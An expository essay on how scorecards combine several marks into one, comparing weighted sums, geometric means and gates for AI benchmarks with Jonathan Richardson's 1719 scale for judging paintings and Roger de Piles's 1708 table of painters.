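# Jonathan Richardson's 1719 scoring of paintings and weighted scorecards for AI systems

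## How a scorecard turns several marks into one

A scorecard is a set of marks that a judge gives to one painting, product or company on several criteria, with or without a total. The English painter Jonathan Richardson proposed one for paintings in 1719, with marks out of eighteen on seven criteria. Research groups and companies now do much the same for AI systems and the firms that make them. A buyer choosing between two paintings or two AI models may find that neither is plainly better. One painting may have splendid colour but weak drawing, while the other is decent in both. Similarly, one model may write good code but get facts wrong, while the other is middling at everything.

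Anyone who combines several marks into a single figure makes four choices. The first is the criteria, the qualities that each get their own mark. The second is a scale for each criterion, such as zero to eighteen or the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. The third is a weight for each criterion, the number that multiplies its mark before the marks are added. The fourth is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns a profile (the separate marks of one candidate) into one result. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same four stages for indices of national wellbeing: measurement, normalisation (converting marks in different units to a common scale), weighting and aggregation.

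Choosing which measures to include in a scorecard can also change how much weight a quality gets. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, gives an example from an index of how ready businesses are for online trade. In 2003, the share of firms using the Internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. An index that includes both, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, gives whatever they have in common a weight of $w_1+w_2$. This is double counting if the two figures measure the same thing, but the correlation alone can't show whether they do.

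### Sums, products and worst marks

The most familiar aggregation rule is the weighted sum. With marks $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and positive weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that add up to 1, it is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

With equal weights this is the ordinary average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) lists it as the default in GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three prominent benchmarks for language models. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models.) The weighted geometric mean multiplies the marks, with the weights as powers:

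$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}.$$

A judge can also report only the lowest mark, $\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, or only the highest, $\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Reporting the highest mostly makes sense when the marks measure danger, so that a higher mark is worse.

Suppose picture A has 16 for colour and 4 for drawing, picture B has 9 for each, and the two criteria have equal weights.

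| Aggregation rule | Picture A (16, 4) | Picture B (9, 9) | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 9 | A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 8 | 9 | B |
| Minimum | 4 | 9 | B |
| Maximum | 16 | 9 | A |

The marks and weights are the same in every row, so the aggregation rule alone determines the winner. The OECD handbook gives the example of two imaginary countries, one with marks of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four marks of 6. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A reader who sees only the average cannot recover the individual marks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that an average may erase the differences needed for a later prediction about an AI system.

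A single formula covers all of these rules. The generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(w_1x_1^p + w_2x_2^p + \dots + w_nx_n^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the weighted sum. The result approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, the minimum as $p$ falls without limit, and the maximum as $p$ rises without limit. Picture A's result falls from 10 at $p=1$ to 8 at $p=0$ and 6.4 at $p=-1$, and approaches its minimum of 4 as $p$ keeps falling. Lower values of $p$ penalize uneven marks more. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call the weighted sum fully compensatory, because a high mark on one criterion can always make up for a low mark on another at a fixed rate. They call the geometric mean partially compensatory and the minimum non-compensatory.

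A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, because the marks are multiplied together. A scorecard can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number, but the final score then depends on the number chosen. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, replaces any zero with $10^{-9}$. Its three metrics run from 0 to 1, so an organisation with one zero and two perfect marks would score 0.001. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for AI models in engineering design and simulation, sets a floor of 0.01, which would give the same three marks a score of about 0.22.

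*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) briefly proves that no choice of weights makes a weighted sum safe when one criterion is critical. Suppose marks run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and the critical criterion has weight $w$, which is below 1. System A gets zero on that criterion and 1 on all the others, for a total of $1-w$. System B gets the same mark on everything, above zero but below $1-w$, so its total is lower than A's. If $w$ is 0.2, A's total of 0.8 beats a B that gets 0.7 on everything, although A fails completely on the critical criterion. A heavier weight reduces the range of such cases but does not eliminate them. The usual remedy is a gate, a condition whose failure sets the result to zero or blocks approval, whatever the other marks. *PhysicsBench* has a gate that removes degenerate models.

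### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, a point lost on the first criterion lowers the total by $w_1$, and a point gained on the second raises it by $w_2$. Offsetting one point lost on the first therefore takes $w_1/w_2$ points on the second. If drawing has a weight of 0.6 and colour 0.2, a picture that loses a point for drawing needs three more for colour to keep the same total, whether its drawing mark was high or low.

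Under the geometric mean, the gain in the second mark needed to offset a loss in the first depends on the marks themselves. For small changes, the ratio of gain to loss is $(w_1/w_2)(x_2/x_1)$. Picture A has 4 for drawing and 16 for colour, so at equal weights a small loss in drawing must be offset by a gain in colour four times as large. In picture B the gain need only equal the loss. If A's drawing fell by a whole point, from 4 to 3, its colour would have to rise from 16 to 21⅓, which is impossible because Richardson's scale stops at 18. At equal weights, an extra point also raises the score more when it is added to a low mark. The OECD's lopsided country can raise its geometric mean by 19 per cent by adding one point to one of its 1s, while the balanced country gains only 4 per cent from an extra point.

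Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to read weights as statements of importance, as many people do. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory of decisions with several criteria, they write that trying to find weights by asking which criterion is "more important" makes no sense. Whether rent is more important than floor space, for example, depends on how many dollars and how many square feet are being compared. Equal weights are exchange rates too, and they can favor one subject over another. If four of six equally weighted criteria concern coding and two concern factual accuracy, coding has two thirds of the total weight.

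*Dynaboard* (2021), an AI leaderboard, estimated how much of each of its other metrics model creators as a group trade for one more point of performance. It then used these exchange rates to convert all the metrics into units of performance. This at least makes the trade-off visible, though an average rate may not suit any particular user.

### Units and ranges

The exchange rate between two marks depends on the scale used for each. If a judge starts to mark colour out of 180 instead of 18 and leaves the two weights equal, an improvement in colour that used to count as much as one point of drawing now counts as much as ten.

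Min-max normalisation, the common way to put every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts the lowest mark among the candidates from each mark and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. How much a point on one criterion counts against a point on another therefore depends on the range of the candidates' marks. Suppose that the models on a leaderboard score between 80 and 90 in coding and between 20 and 80 in factual accuracy. Model P has 90 and 50, and model Q has 85 and 70. After normalisation, with equal weights, P gets 0.75 and Q gets 0.67. Then a weak model joins with 40 in coding and an accuracy score within the existing range. The coding range widens to 40–90, P stays at 0.75 and Q rises to 0.87. Q now ranks above P, although neither model's original marks have changed.

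Z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a mark lies from the average, also depend on what else is on the list. *Dynaboard* tried ranking models by their average z-score, and on two of the tasks the language model BERT came out below a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

The geometric mean is less sensitive to units. Multiplying every candidate's mark on one criterion by ten multiplies all the geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it for this reason to combine the energy that language models consume on seven sets of tasks. Rankings by plain sum and by geometric mean were nearly identical in that case, with rank correlations between 0.985 and 0.995.

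### Ordinal and interval scales

A more basic worry is that the marks may not measure amounts at all. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order of the marks has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between marks also mean equal differences in the quality, although the zero point is arbitrary.

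Averages need an interval scale, on which the steps between marks are equal. If the marks for pictures A and B are only ordinal, the judge may replace every 9 with 11 without changing their order, because 11 also lies between 4 and 16. Picture B's average is then 11, which overtakes A's 10. The minimum still favours B, and does so under any relabelling that keeps the order, provided the judge relabels colour and drawing in the same way. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal marks, which in his experience often led to useful results, but he advised caution because unequal steps between the marks introduce error.

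Rules that use ratios, such as the geometric mean, also need a true zero. The OECD handbook combines temperature and humidity for two imaginary countries, dividing each figure by that of the leading country. For the same weather, one country's index rises from 2003 to 2004 if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit, though both changes are too small to show at three decimal places.

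Marks for AI models are hard to place in this scheme. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a hypothetical capability score as an example of an interval scale. The score would come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A raw percentage gives the exact share of questions a model answered correctly, but a rise from 50 to 60 per cent may not take the same extra ability as a rise from 85 to 95. Averaging percentages assumes that equal rises reflect equal gains in ability.

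### Dominance, and when adding is right

Some comparisons escape all these difficulties. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Bouyssou and Pirlot work through the case of a consultant choosing among five offices. Office b is a 25-minute commute away, is close to 80 per cent of his clients, has telephone and fax, measures 700 square feet and costs 1,700 dollars a month. Office e is the same size but farther away, close to fewer clients, without services and 50 dollars dearer. If higher marks always mean better, the difference between the two weighted sums is

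$$w_1(b_1-e_1) + w_2(b_2-e_2) + \dots + w_n(b_n-e_n),$$

where no term is negative and at least one is positive. Positive weights therefore cannot put e ahead. Ordinal marks are enough here, since relabelling a criterion without disturbing its order leaves the dominance in place. The minimum cannot reverse dominance either, though it can hide it: a profile of 5 and 9 ties with one of 5 and 7.

Office e is the only one that drops out this way, so for the rest the consultant has to name exchange rates. Office c has a 20-minute commute, and 70 per cent of his clients are nearby. He decides that he would accept five more minutes of travel to have 78 per cent nearby. He prices services and floor space in monthly rent in the same way and ends up with office d, the most expensive of the five. His rates need not be constant. Starting from 78 per cent, he might want ten more points for the same five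 minutes. The step from 70 to 78 would then be worth as much to him as the step from 78 to 88. By repeating the question, he can build an interval scale for client access from his trade-offs.

Adding marks of this kind represents his preferences only if trade-offs among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others, a condition that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discuss in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The amount of client access he would give up to save five minutes' travel, for example, must be the same in a cramped office as in a spacious one. The condition is necessary because two offices with the same floor space, large or small, get the same number of points for it, so floor space cannot affect which of them scores higher.

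The condition is also very nearly sufficient. As Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, put it, with three or more criteria an additive score

$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n) = w_1v_1(x_1) + \dots + w_nv_n(x_n)$$

exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, which means that the condition holds for every subset of them. They trace the theorem to work by Gérard Debreu in 1960 as well as to Keeney and Raiffa. Bouyssou and Pirlot spell out the background assumptions. The person can rank any two profiles without going in circles, the scales are fine enough for exact trade-offs, and no mark is so good that a finite number of smaller steps could never reach it. Two criteria need an extra rule. If $(a,p)$ is as good as $(b,q)$, and $(b,r)$ is as good as $(c,p)$, then $(a,r)$ must be as good as $(c,q)$.

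The geometric mean passes the same test, because its logarithm is a weighted sum of the marks' logarithms. The minimum fails because once one mark is as low as possible, differences among the others no longer affect the overall score.

The theorem guarantees that suitable functions $v_1,\dots,v_n$ exist, but a judge who marks each criterion on its own may not find them. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life as its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy the condition because logarithms turn the product into a sum. Asked which quality lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6. The correct additive score puts the midpoint at about 0.45, so adding up the natural answers can rank lives wrongly. Marking criteria one at a time and then adding also assumes that an improvement on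 one criterion is worth the same whatever the other marks are. That assumption fails here because an improvement in quality is worth more to someone who will live longer.

Preferential independence can fail. Many people, for example, prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A score that adds a mark for the dish to a mark for the wine cannot express this, whatever the weights, because red would need a higher mark than white with beef and a lower mark with fish. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision theorists blame such failures on a poor choice of criteria. In this example, an additive score is possible if the judge gives a separate mark for how well the wine suits the dish.

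## Richardson's scale of 1719 and the Van Dyck portrait

Jonathan Richardson (about 1665–1745) was a London portrait painter and one of the first English writers on the theory of art. According to the 1823 Encyclopaedia Britannica article *Richardson*, his father-in-law apprenticed him against his wishes to a scrivener, a clerk who drew up legal documents. The scrivener died six years later, and at twenty Richardson became a pupil of the painter John Riley. He stood at the head of his profession once his rivals Kneller and Dahl were gone. The article praises the strength and boldness of his colouring but says his men lack dignity and his women lack grace. On his own scale, he would score high for colouring and low for grace and greatness.

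In 1715 Richardson published *An Essay on the Theory of Painting*, which he wrote mainly for other painters. Mount (2020), in *Shaftesbury v. Richardson*, calls it the first substantial and largely original theory of art by a British writer. Richardson wrote his next book, *Two Discourses* (1719), for people who looked at pictures and bought them. Mount describes these readers as upper-class art lovers. Keser (2022), in *Sanat Eleştirisinin Edebi Eleştiriden Kopuşu ve 18. Yüzyılda Eleştiri Ölçekleri*, a Turkish study of eighteenth-century scales for judging art, says instead that they were a middle class that was starting to collect. In the first discourse, Richardson promises to show readers how to judge whether a picture is good, who painted it, and whether it is an original or a copy. His scale of marks is for the first of these tasks.

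Richardson believed that people could learn to judge pictures because good painting followed rules, which he reduced to seven. Keser reports that Richardson thought a gentleman who understood these rules thoroughly and applied them to the masters' work with some good sense would qualify as a good judge. But to tell degrees of goodness apart, a critic also had to know the art well and constantly look at the best examples. Marking a painting out of eighteen requires judging degrees of goodness, so Richardson's book alone could not teach anyone to do it.

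### Seven criteria and four bands

Richardson scored paintings on seven criteria, which he called heads. His seven rules match them almost one for one and give a fair idea of what each mark measures.

| Criterion | What the matching rule requires |
|---|---|
| Composition | One main light, with connected and contrasting parts that together satisfy the eye |
| Colouring | Natural, beautiful and clean colours, whether the effect is cheerful or severe |
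| Handling | Paint that a light and accurate hand seems to have laid on, thickly or thinly |
| Drawing | Nothing flat, lame or out of proportion, and proportions that suit the person |
| Invention | A finely imagined subject, which the painter improves where possible |
| Expression | Feeling that suits the subject and the characters, strong enough to be clear |
| Grace and greatness | Nature as the foundation, but raised and improved |

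In the *Theory*, Richardson insisted that these qualities were "really distinct from each other" and that none implied another. He was defending his use of more qualities than some earlier writers, such as the French critic Roger de Piles, whose table of 1708 was his model and used only four. Richardson's argument concerns what the words mean. Qualities that are distinct in this sense can still rise and fall together, for example if well-drawn pictures are usually also well coloured.

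Richardson's form also has entries for advantage, pleasure and the sublime. Advantage presumably means the good a picture does its viewer, since he thought portraits could make people behave better.

Hamlett and Bonett's *Sublime Portraiture* quotes Richardson's division of good painting into three classes: the mediocre, or "indifferently good", the excellent and the sublime. Marks from 5 to 12 are mediocre, 13 to 16 excellent, and 17 and 18 sublime. Marks from 1 to 4 mean bad. Richardson thought bad pictures unworthy of notice, but he kept these marks because a good picture may be bad in some respects.

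Richardson described the mediocre class as large in extent, the excellent as much narrower and the sublime as narrower still. His scale closely matches this, with bands of eight, four and two marks. Anyone who wants to add the marks needs to know what he meant by extent. If he meant that a large class covers a wide range of quality, each mark may stand for a similar amount of quality. But if a class is large because most pictures fall into it, the number of marks reflects only how many pictures a critic has to tell apart.

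Scores of 17 and 18 stand for the sublime only on criteria where sublimity is possible, such as expression. On the others, such as handling, 18 is just the highest degree of excellence.

### The pocket-book

Richardson wanted his readers to carry a small pocket-book with a form ready on every leaf. In front of a picture, the viewer would write down the painter's name, the subject and the date, and then put a number under each criterion. This would give him "a more clear, and distinct idea" of the picture and exercise his judgement, and the notes would help him remember it.

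The most original use of the marks came months or years later, when the viewer could return to the same picture with his old marks and see whether his judgement had changed, and in what respect. This is an early version of what psychologists now call test-retest reliability, the agreement between two measurements of the same thing at different times. If his mark for drawing moved from 10 to 15 between visits, he might have learned more about drawing, the light in the room might have been different, or his marks might be unreliable.

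This use needs no total and no weights. The viewer compares his old and new marks for drawing, then those for colouring. A total could hide the change he is looking for. If he lowers colouring from 17 to 15 and raises drawing from 10 to 12, the total stays the same although he has changed his mind about both. The comparison also works if the marks are only ordinal, as long as he uses the numbers the same way on both days.

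Hamlett and Bonett note that Richardson also changed his published example of sublime art, from Michelangelo's in the first edition of the *Theory* to Raphael's in the second, ten years later. Without marks from both dates, a reader can't tell whether he had revised his opinion of Michelangelo or just preferred a new example.

### The Countess Dowager of Exeter

Richardson demonstrated the scale on Anthony van Dyck's portrait of Frances Cecil, Countess Dowager of Exeter. The painting is now lost, but William Faithorne engraved it. Hamlett and Bonett say that Richardson knew the picture from a print in his collection. This is hard to reconcile with his high mark for colouring, since an engraving could not have shown him Van Dyck's colours.

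A portrait depends heavily on the face, so Richardson gave the face a column of its own, which he thought unnecessary for other kinds of picture. Keser reports these marks:

| Criterion | Higher column | Lower column |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 18 | 10 |
| Colouring | 18 | 17 |
| Handling | 18 | 17 |
| Drawing | 17 | 10 |
| Invention | 18 | 18 |
| Expression | 18 | 18 |
| Grace and greatness | 18 | 18 |
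| *Sum (not Richardson's)* | *125* | *108* |
| *Mean (not Richardson's)* | *17.9* | *15.4* |

Keser takes the lower scores to be for the face, and concludes that Richardson found the face mediocre and the rest of the picture superb. The columns are probably the other way round. Composition concerns the arrangement of light and masses across a picture, so a 10 makes more sense for the whole canvas than for a face. Richardson also most admired things in or around the face. He praised the calm sorrow in the countess's eyes, and thought the veil Van Dyck used to hide her lack of eyebrows added grace. It would be odd for him to call the face the most important part of a portrait, give it 10 for drawing, and then give the whole picture 17.

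Richardson's argument supports the same conclusion. Hamlett and Bonett say that he used the portrait to show that a picture could be sublime without top marks for everything. The higher column would illustrate this poorly, because it falls one point short of perfection. Even on Keser's reading, "mediocre" is a strange way to describe a face with three 18s and two 17s.

One column is higher than the other on four criteria and equal on three, so it dominates the other regardless of which one is for the face.

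### An excellent average and a sublime picture

Neither Keser nor Hamlett and Bonett give a total for the portrait. The scores in the lower column add up to 108 out of a possible 126. Their mean is 15.4, which is in the band Richardson called excellent, yet he presented the portrait as an example of the sublime. If the lower column is for the whole picture, the mean conflicts with his judgment. If Keser has the columns right, the picture's mean is 17.9 and there is no conflict.

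Of the other aggregation rules from the previous section, only the maximum, 18, reaches the sublime for the lower column. The geometric mean is 15.0, again excellent, and the minimum is 10, which is mediocre.

Under Richardson's own rule, only history paintings (scenes from the Bible, myth or history) and portraits could be sublime, and such a picture had to excel in grace and greatness, in invention or in expression. Elsewhere he added composition to the list. Van Dyck's portrait scored 18 for each of the first three, so its 10s for composition and drawing do not count against it. Hamlett and Bonett trace this tolerance to *On the Sublime*, an ancient Greek treatise on writing by an unknown author whom scholars call Pseudo-Longinus. He argued that a work became sublime because some of its elements were superlative, not because it had no faults.

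Hamlett and Bonett take excellence in some elements to be enough for sublimity. If a 17 or 18 on any one of the three criteria is enough, no set of weights can turn a weighted average into Richardson's rule. Suppose that a portrait gets 16 for everything. None of its marks reaches the sublime, and its average is 16 whatever the weights. A second portrait gets 18 for expression and 10 for everything else. If expression has weight $w$, the second portrait's average is

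$$10(1-w) + 18w = 10 + 8w,$$

which is above 16 only if $w$ is more than ¾. The same argument applies to a portrait with its single 18 for invention, and to one with its single 18 for grace and greatness. Each of the three weights would therefore have to be above ¾, but all seven together can only add up to 1.

Richardson may not have accepted such a lopsided picture as sublime. In his sentence he states what a sublime picture must have, and he never had to defend one with only one great quality, because Van Dyck's has three. Suitable weights are easy to find for this portrait alone. If composition and drawing have a weight of 0.05 each and the other five criteria share the rest, the lower column's average is above 16.

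The restriction to two kinds of picture works as a gate, so a landscape with 18 on every criterion, a perfect total of 126, still could not be sublime. Critics usually placed history painting above every other kind, and Keser suggests that Richardson may have raised portraits to the same level partly because he painted them himself.

An unweighted total would also favour qualities other than those he cared about most. Composition, colouring, handling and drawing would supply four sevenths of the points, although of these only composition could arguably make a picture sublime. Pairing grace with greatness also affects the result. If they were separate criteria scored 18 each, the lower column's mean would rise from 15.4 to 15.75.

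### Whether the marks can be added

The definitions of the bands don't make the steps between marks equal. The marks from 13 to 16 are four degrees of excellence and 17 is sublime, but going from 16 to 17 could be a much larger improvement than going from 15 to 16.

Suppose one picture gets 18 for expression and 8 for drawing, and another gets 13 and 12. The first wins by 26 to 25. Now suppose Richardson had used 15 for his highest degree instead of 18, and 13.4, 13.8, 14.2 and 14.6 for the four degrees between 13 and the top. The degrees would keep their order, so the pictures would rank the same on each criterion, but the second picture would win by 25 to 23. If the marks are only ordinal, adding them cannot show which picture is better.

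The Van Dyck's ranking is just as sensitive to the numbers chosen for the sublime. Its lower column adds up to 108, against 112 for the portrait with 16 for everything. If Richardson had numbered his two sublime degrees 18 and 19 instead of 17 and 18, the Van Dyck would have won by 113 to 112. Leaving one number unused between the excellent and the sublime would have been a modest change for someone who thought that the sublime had to be marvellous and surprising.

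On the other hand, the halving of the bands suggests that Richardson chose his numbers with some care for how wide a range each class covered. He also liked to count merits. In the *Theory* he argued that a painter of the second or third rank deserved as much esteem as someone of the first rank in another profession, if both positions required as many good qualities. But in the same passage he says that a picture is worth valuing if it has just one of the qualities of painting in a considerable degree, which is closer to taking the highest mark than to adding the marks up.

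Even if the steps within each criterion were equal, a critic who adds the scores would also need to know how much a point on one criterion counts relative to a point on another. Richardson gave no such weights, and his rule for the sublime is hard to reconcile with any. Under that rule, a portrait with 16 for invention, expression, and grace and greatness does not become sublime when its drawing improves from 10 to 18.

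A critic could still reproduce the rule by adding, but only after converting the marks. For a history painting or portrait, he could count one point for each 17 or 18 on the three decisive criteria, ignore all other marks, and call the picture sublime if it had at least one point. This sum gives the right class but discards almost everything the viewer wrote in the pocket-book.

### The complaint about de Piles

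*The Works of Jonathan Richardson*, a collected edition of 1792, contains a complaint about de Piles, who had marked painters, not single pictures, on composition, drawing, colouring and expression. The writer calls de Piles's scale curious and useful, but objects that it omits considerable parts of painting and so gives a false idea of the masters. It makes Rembrandt seem equal to Giulio Romano, Raphael's pupil, and superior to Michelangelo and Parmigianino. The writer believes de Piles would have corrected this by including invention, greatness and grace and marking them justly, but adds that nobody could give marks that pleased everyone.

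The objection assumes that a reader adds the columns. As Keser notes, de Piles didn't calculate an overall score himself. Rembrandt comes out ahead because his marks add up to 50 and Michelangelo's to 37. Three more columns could reverse the order if Michelangelo beat Rembrandt by more than 13 points across them. That is an average of a little over four points per column, which is not much on a scale of eighteen.

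The argument starts from a ranking that the writer already believes and works back to the criteria that would produce it. This can be a fair way to find an omission, since someone who is sure that Michelangelo was the greater painter has reason to ask which of his merits the four columns miss. But an admirer of Rembrandt could do the same, and add columns for whatever Rembrandt did best. Richardson claims that his seven qualities are all necessary to the art, which at least gives a reason for including them that does not depend on which painter ranks highest.

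It is doubtful that Richardson wrote the passage. It is on page 283, eight pages after the start of a section called "Cautions to Collectors", which the title page of the 1792 edition lists among its additions. The title page of *The Works of Mr. Jonathan Richardson*, which his son prepared for the press in 1773, names only the *Theory* and the two discourses. The passage could instead introduce the table of eminent painters that starts on page 284, and it might be by neither Richardson nor whoever wrote the "Cautions". Invention, grace and greatness are Richardson's own criteria, which is some evidence that he wrote it, but an editor of his works would also have known them. Richardson included work by Rembrandt among his examples of the sublime, but this does not rule him out, since he could have admired a particular Rembrandt and still ranked the painter below Michelangelo.

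### Being struck before marking

Richardson described the sublime by its effect on the viewer. It had to "strike vehemently upon the mind" and captivate it irresistibly. A viewer does not come to feel this by adding up marks. The form allows for this with an entry for the sublime beside the seven criteria, which would be redundant if the other marks settled whether a picture was sublime.

A viewer who is overwhelmed by a portrait before he takes out his pocket-book to mark it may give high marks for invention, expression and grace because of that one impression. The three 18s would then not be separate evidence that the picture is great, and adding them would count the same impression three times. Richardson insists that the qualities are distinct, but a viewer can understand the difference between grace and expression and still let his feeling about one raise his mark for the other. Returning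 months later helps only if the first impression has faded, and a picture that strikes him just as hard the second time may get the same marks for the same reason.

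## De Piles, Akenside and de Mairan: what to count and how to combine it

Roger de Piles (1635–1709), whose table of painters was Richardson's model, was a French diplomat and critic who had learned to paint. For much of his life he argued that colour mattered as much as drawing, and he admired Rubens above all other painters. The French Academy of Painting ranked drawing higher, because it associated drawing with reason and colour with the senses, but it admitted him in 1699. The quarrel was over by 1708, when he printed the table at the end of his *Cours de peinture par principes*.

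De Piles called the table a *balance*, the French word for a pair of scales. He explained that some people had asked him how much merit each well-known painter had, so he marked each of them on four criteria. Spoerhase (2018), in the New Left Review essay *Rankings*, counts 57 painters, while other scholars count 56 or 58. The scale nominally runs to 20, but de Piles reserved 20 for a perfection that nobody fully knows and 19 for the highest degree we know, which no painter had reached. The painters who came closest got 18, which is also the top mark on Richardson's scale.

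Although de Piles printed no totals, he wrote that by gathering together a painter's parts one could judge how much the whole weighs, which comes close to telling readers to add. He also said that he had made the table more to amuse himself than to win anyone over. Four of the rows, with the sums added, are:

| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | *Sum (not de Piles's)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
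| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | *65* |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | *65* |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | *37* |
| Caravaggio | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | *28* |

Raphael and Rubens share the highest sum in the table. Raphael is five points ahead in drawing and one in expression, and Rubens is five ahead in colour and one in composition. If composition and expression have equal weights, giving drawing more weight than colour puts Raphael first, and giving it less puts Rubens first. The tie therefore depends on giving equal weight to drawing and colour, the two qualities that de Piles and the Academy had quarrelled about.

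Some comparisons need no weights. In *Évaluer l'Art* (2014), Ginsburgh and Weyers point out that Raphael has higher marks than Charles Le Brun, Louis XIV's official painter, on all four criteria. Poussin and Rubens cannot be ranked this way, because Poussin has the higher mark for drawing and Rubens has higher marks for the other three. Among ten of the leading painters, only a handful of pairs can be ranked without weights.

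### Sobry's charge

The French writer Jean-François Sobry attacked the table in 1810, in a passage Keser quotes. He thought the idea ingenious, but said that de Piles, out of passion for the great colourists, had favoured them so heavily that he seemed to have invented the table to spread his prejudices. Sobry thought it made real injustice look like justice, and he was indignant that Rubens had 65 points and Poussin only 53.

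The marks give this charge some support. Without the colour column, Michelangelo, Rembrandt and Titian tie at 33 points each. With it, Titian has 51, Rembrandt 50 and Michelangelo 37. But the table as a whole does not favour colourists. The painters with at least 16 for colour average about 44 in total, close to the overall average of 43, while those with at least 16 for drawing average about 51. Many fine colourists, such as Caravaggio, did badly on the other criteria. Someone who wanted to rig the table for colour could have done it far more effectively, but the averages don't show whether de Piles marked any particular painter fairly.

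Sobry then marked 25 painters himself. He kept de Piles's four criteria and equal weights, and got the ranking he preferred by changing only the marks. He gave Poussin 18 each for composition, drawing and expression and 9 for colour, three more than de Piles had given him for colour. Poussin's total of 63 put him level with Raphael. Tintoretto, Rembrandt and Teniers, all admired for their colour, came last, largely because Sobry gave them low marks for expression.

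Sobry did not much trust his own version either. He thought such scales frightened artists and made art lovers fussy, and he advised his audience to love what is beautiful without weighing it and to leave scales to merchants.

### Testing the marks against prices

Graddy (2012), in *The Extraordinary Art Critic Roger de Piles*, tested the marks against prices from merchants' records of two sets of sales. The larger set covers 4,136 sales between the 1920s and 2010 of work by 54 painters. For each criterion, she estimated how much the price changes with one more point, holding constant the painting's size, the year of sale and the painter's other marks.

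| Criterion | Change in price per extra point | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | about +6% | Yes |
| Colour | about +5% | Yes |
| Expression | about +2% | No |
| Drawing | about −3% | No |

These are averages over some ninety years. Graddy's other data set, taken from Gerald Reitlinger's book *The Economics of Taste*, covers selected sales of famous works by 24 of the painters and goes back to the first half of the eighteenth century. No criterion had a reliable effect on price over the whole period, because the effects changed. An extra point for drawing was associated with prices about 11 per cent higher in 1791–1810 and about 11 per cent lower in 1911–30. Graddy also sees a rise in the value of colour, though less clearly. An extra point for colour was associated with prices 27 per cent higher in 1931–50, but slightly lower in the 1950s.

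She also split the painters by their total marks. Between 1920 and 2010, prices for those with more than 44 marks rose by 7.3 per cent a year, against 3.5 per cent for the rest, before allowing for inflation. In the older set, from 1740 to 1960, the figures were 2.0 and 1.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Her list of marks contains at least one error, because it gives Dürer the same marks as Andrea del Sarto, a total of 45, when de Piles's marks for Dürer add up to 36. If the calculation used the wrong total, Dürer was in the wrong group, but he accounts for only 34 of the 4,136 sales.

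A match between marks and prices shows that the marks carry information about what later buyers wanted, but not that de Piles had measured quality. As Graddy notes, the painters were born on average about 150 years before the table and were already famous, so de Piles may have partly recorded their reputations, which buyers also paid for. The difference in price growth since 1920 is harder to explain this way, because prices in 1920 already reflected each painter's fame, and that fame would have had to increase for his prices to grow faster than others'. But even that difference shows only that taste moved towards the painters de Piles had marked highly.

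Prices are an even worse test of a single criterion. If de Piles had marked drawing perfectly but buyers stopped caring about it, his marks would be right but would not predict prices. Sales also leave out most of the pictures that museums hold. The larger set of sales includes one Michelangelo and 451 works by Luca Giordano.

Prices can also supply weights. Ginsburgh and Weyers estimated them from auction prices from 1977 to 1993, and got 54 per cent for colour, 23 for composition, 19 for expression and 3 for drawing. With these weights Rubens beats Raphael by about 17 to 14, and Caravaggio beats Michelangelo by about 10 to 6, although he was nine points behind in the plain sum. The weights reflect the preferences of buyers at the end of the twentieth century, and Ginsburgh and Weyers say that the price of a work is often far from a measure of its aesthetic value.

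### Testing de Piles against himself

If the marks express de Piles's own judgment, they should match his other writings. In *De Piles, Drawing and Color*, Ginsburgh and Weyers (2002) compared the marks with the number of lines he gave each painter in his *Abrégé de la vie des peintres* (1699), a book of painters' lives. For the 54 painters with a mark on every criterion, the four marks accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in length. The number of each artist's paintings in Louis XIV's collection accounted for 58 per cent.

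The match is weak, but length is only a rough measure of esteem. A biographer may write more about a painter because more is known about his life, or because his pictures hang nearby. De Piles could have written at length about Michelangelo and still thought him a poor colourist.

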